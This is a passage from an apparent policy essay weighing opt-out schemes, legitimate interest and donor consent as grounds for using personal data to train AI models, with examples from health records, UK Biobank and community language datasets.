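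Public oversight can also protect people better than individual consent. Patients who sign a consent form cannot check every later project, but an access body can refuse a permit, and a law can forbid insurers to use the data regardless of what patients have signed. An automatic ban may be more useful than a choice to people who have little time or confidence in dealing with officials.

One objection to an opt-out is that it treats silence as agreement, when many people will not know they could refuse. Those who object are likely to be better informed than the rest. An opt-out also leaves individuals to protect their own privacy, and people with the most to fear from exposure, such as patients with a stigmatised illness, may be least able to do so and may avoid care instead.

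An opt-out scheme can lose support quickly. In 2021 the government planned to collect general practice records in England centrally. More than a million people, about 2% of the population, opted out in a single month, and the government postponed the plan. That opt-out rate was over 40 times the rate at which UK Biobank's participants confirmed their withdrawal after the attempted sale of their data. UK Biobank's participants had volunteered because they wanted to support research, which probably explains part of the difference. But they had also received an explanation and decided to take part, which may have made them more patient when things went wrong.

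An opt-out is easiest to defend for health records under a system like the Health Data Space, where a public body reviews each use, harmful uses are illegal and patients can refuse without giving reasons. It would be fairer still if doctors told patients about it directly. Parts of this argument do not apply to Article 88bis. A company that trains on old social media posts decides for itself whether its interest is strong enough, its shareholders receive the profits, and people may have to justify their objections. The clause would benefit developers of general-purpose models most, although supporters of training without consent often cite medical progress.

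### Why a developer might still want donated data

Consent remains useful for sensitive data outside the health system. Suppose a company wants to detect early signs of depression in people's voices. It needs recordings linked to diagnoses, and because it would be seeking this sensitive data deliberately, the Omnibus exception would not apply. Hospitals rarely record conversations with patients, so the Health Data Space may not have the recordings. The simplest lawful source would be people who agreed to be recorded.

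Legitimate interest can allow developers to use existing data without consent, but some of the data they need does not exist until people create it. Te Hiku Media's volunteers recorded phrases because the station asked them to, so nobody could have scraped those recordings beforehand. Developers of tools for small languages, rare accents or sign languages will often be in the same position. They may also want information that only a donor can give, such as which dialect the donor speaks.

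Consent can also reduce legal risk, but only if the steward manages it well. A company relying on legitimate interest may train a model for months before a regulator decides that it misjudged people's expectations. Valid consent avoids that dispute, and donors who wrote the text can give a copyright licence at the same time. But consent is invalid if the form was too vague, and donors can withdraw it at any time, whereas a company relying on legitimate interest can sometimes refuse an objection. A developer with a good case for legitimate interest may therefore reasonably consider consent riskier.

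The value of trust is harder to estimate. Berjon argues that good regulation supports competitiveness because businesses and citizens invest and build where rules are clear and protections dependable. A developer who depends on a hospital, a school or a language community for its next dataset has a practical reason to ask permission, because those partners can refuse, while a company that collects its data from the open web has much less to lose by not asking. The YouGov poll suggests that many Europeans would approve of a model trained with permission, but it did not test whether they would pay more for one or use one that worked less well.

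Companies collect data with consent when they need data they cannot find on the web. Meta relies on legitimate interest to train on users' posts, but it paid people for the voice recordings it used to test speech recognition for fairness. Volunteers could have supplied such recordings, and a data altruism organisation could offer them to any developer working on accessible public services, including those that cannot afford to pay.
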